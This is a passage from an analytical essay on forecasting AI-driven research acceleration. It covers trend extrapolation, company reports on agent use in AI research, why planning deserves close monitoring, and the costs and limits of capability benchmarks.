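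Two measurements are also a weak basis for forecasting. The share will be about 51% in February 2027 if it keeps gaining 25 points every six months, but about 92% if its odds keep growing by the same factor. Both are ordinary ways to extend a trend, and a policymaker would prepare very differently for each result.

Leading a quarter of the work also does not make research a quarter faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet doubling its pace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by November METR had concluded that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. If progress in general doubled in speed, time horizons would double every 1.8 months and grow about a hundredfold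 a year instead of tenfold. A three-month-old usage record would then describe models with less than a third of the current horizon.

There are good reasons to expect less than that. OpenAI points out in *Research acceleration* (2026) that as agents take over some research tasks, the tasks they do worst take up more of people's time and hold back the rest. The supply of computing power is another limit. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

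OpenAI's data also give a limited view of how AI spreads through one field. The company sorted its agents' output using a list of AI research tasks that Epoch AI modeled on O*NET. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but still very little high-level planning. This is roughly the order we would expect if AI spread between related tasks, although task difficulty would also predict it.

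Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Ranking tasks by how close they are to coding would have wrongly put the inference tasks first.

Monitoring of AI research should probably focus most on planning, because planning is far from what agents mostly do and because the pace of research may be limited for as long as people decide what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a related Anthropic experiment, which compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A rapid rise in such a figure while agents also began to set research priorities would be more worrying than agents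 writing more code.

Outsiders may not see that evidence in time. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but outside forecasters could not check them or use the data in a monitor. Usage records can't replace this evidence because they don't cover models that the public can't yet use.

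### Testing capability directly

Forecasters can test models on the tasks themselves instead of forecasting from related tasks. Tests measure what AI can do now, can be run on unreleased models if the company allows it, and produce a series of dated results that a forecaster can extend. They don't require assuming that AI's abilities cluster as human skills do. These are large advantages over density for warning of a jump.

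Their main weakness is that good tests are expensive and go out of date quickly. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the best model's horizon is 27 hours today, then at the current pace a new model could do half of those tasks within about a month. The interval around Cotra's 12-hour figure shows how uncertain estimates become when harder tasks aren't ready in time.

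Tests also tend to cover work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America describes two of METR's attempts to measure judgment, in which models designed new AI evaluations and graded philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did. Still, the newest models' rating for designing evaluations had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Ratings like these can show change, but they are too coarse to show when a jump happened.

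Success on a test can also greatly overstate success at work. Naam extrapolated METR's horizons from the models' scores on a broader benchmark index, and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of agents. For 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain some of this gap, and so may real requests that are vague or impossible to fulfill. But a gap this large means that test scores could point to a transformation of office work long before office workers noticed any difference.

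Relatedness could make direct testing cheaper by helping testing organizations choose tasks, since testing every new model on all 18,000 would be too expensive. An organization could spend most of its budget on high-density tasks, where new successes are most likely, and the rest on a random sample of the others, where success would be most surprising. The random sample is essential because without it the organization would find new abilities only among the high-density tasks.
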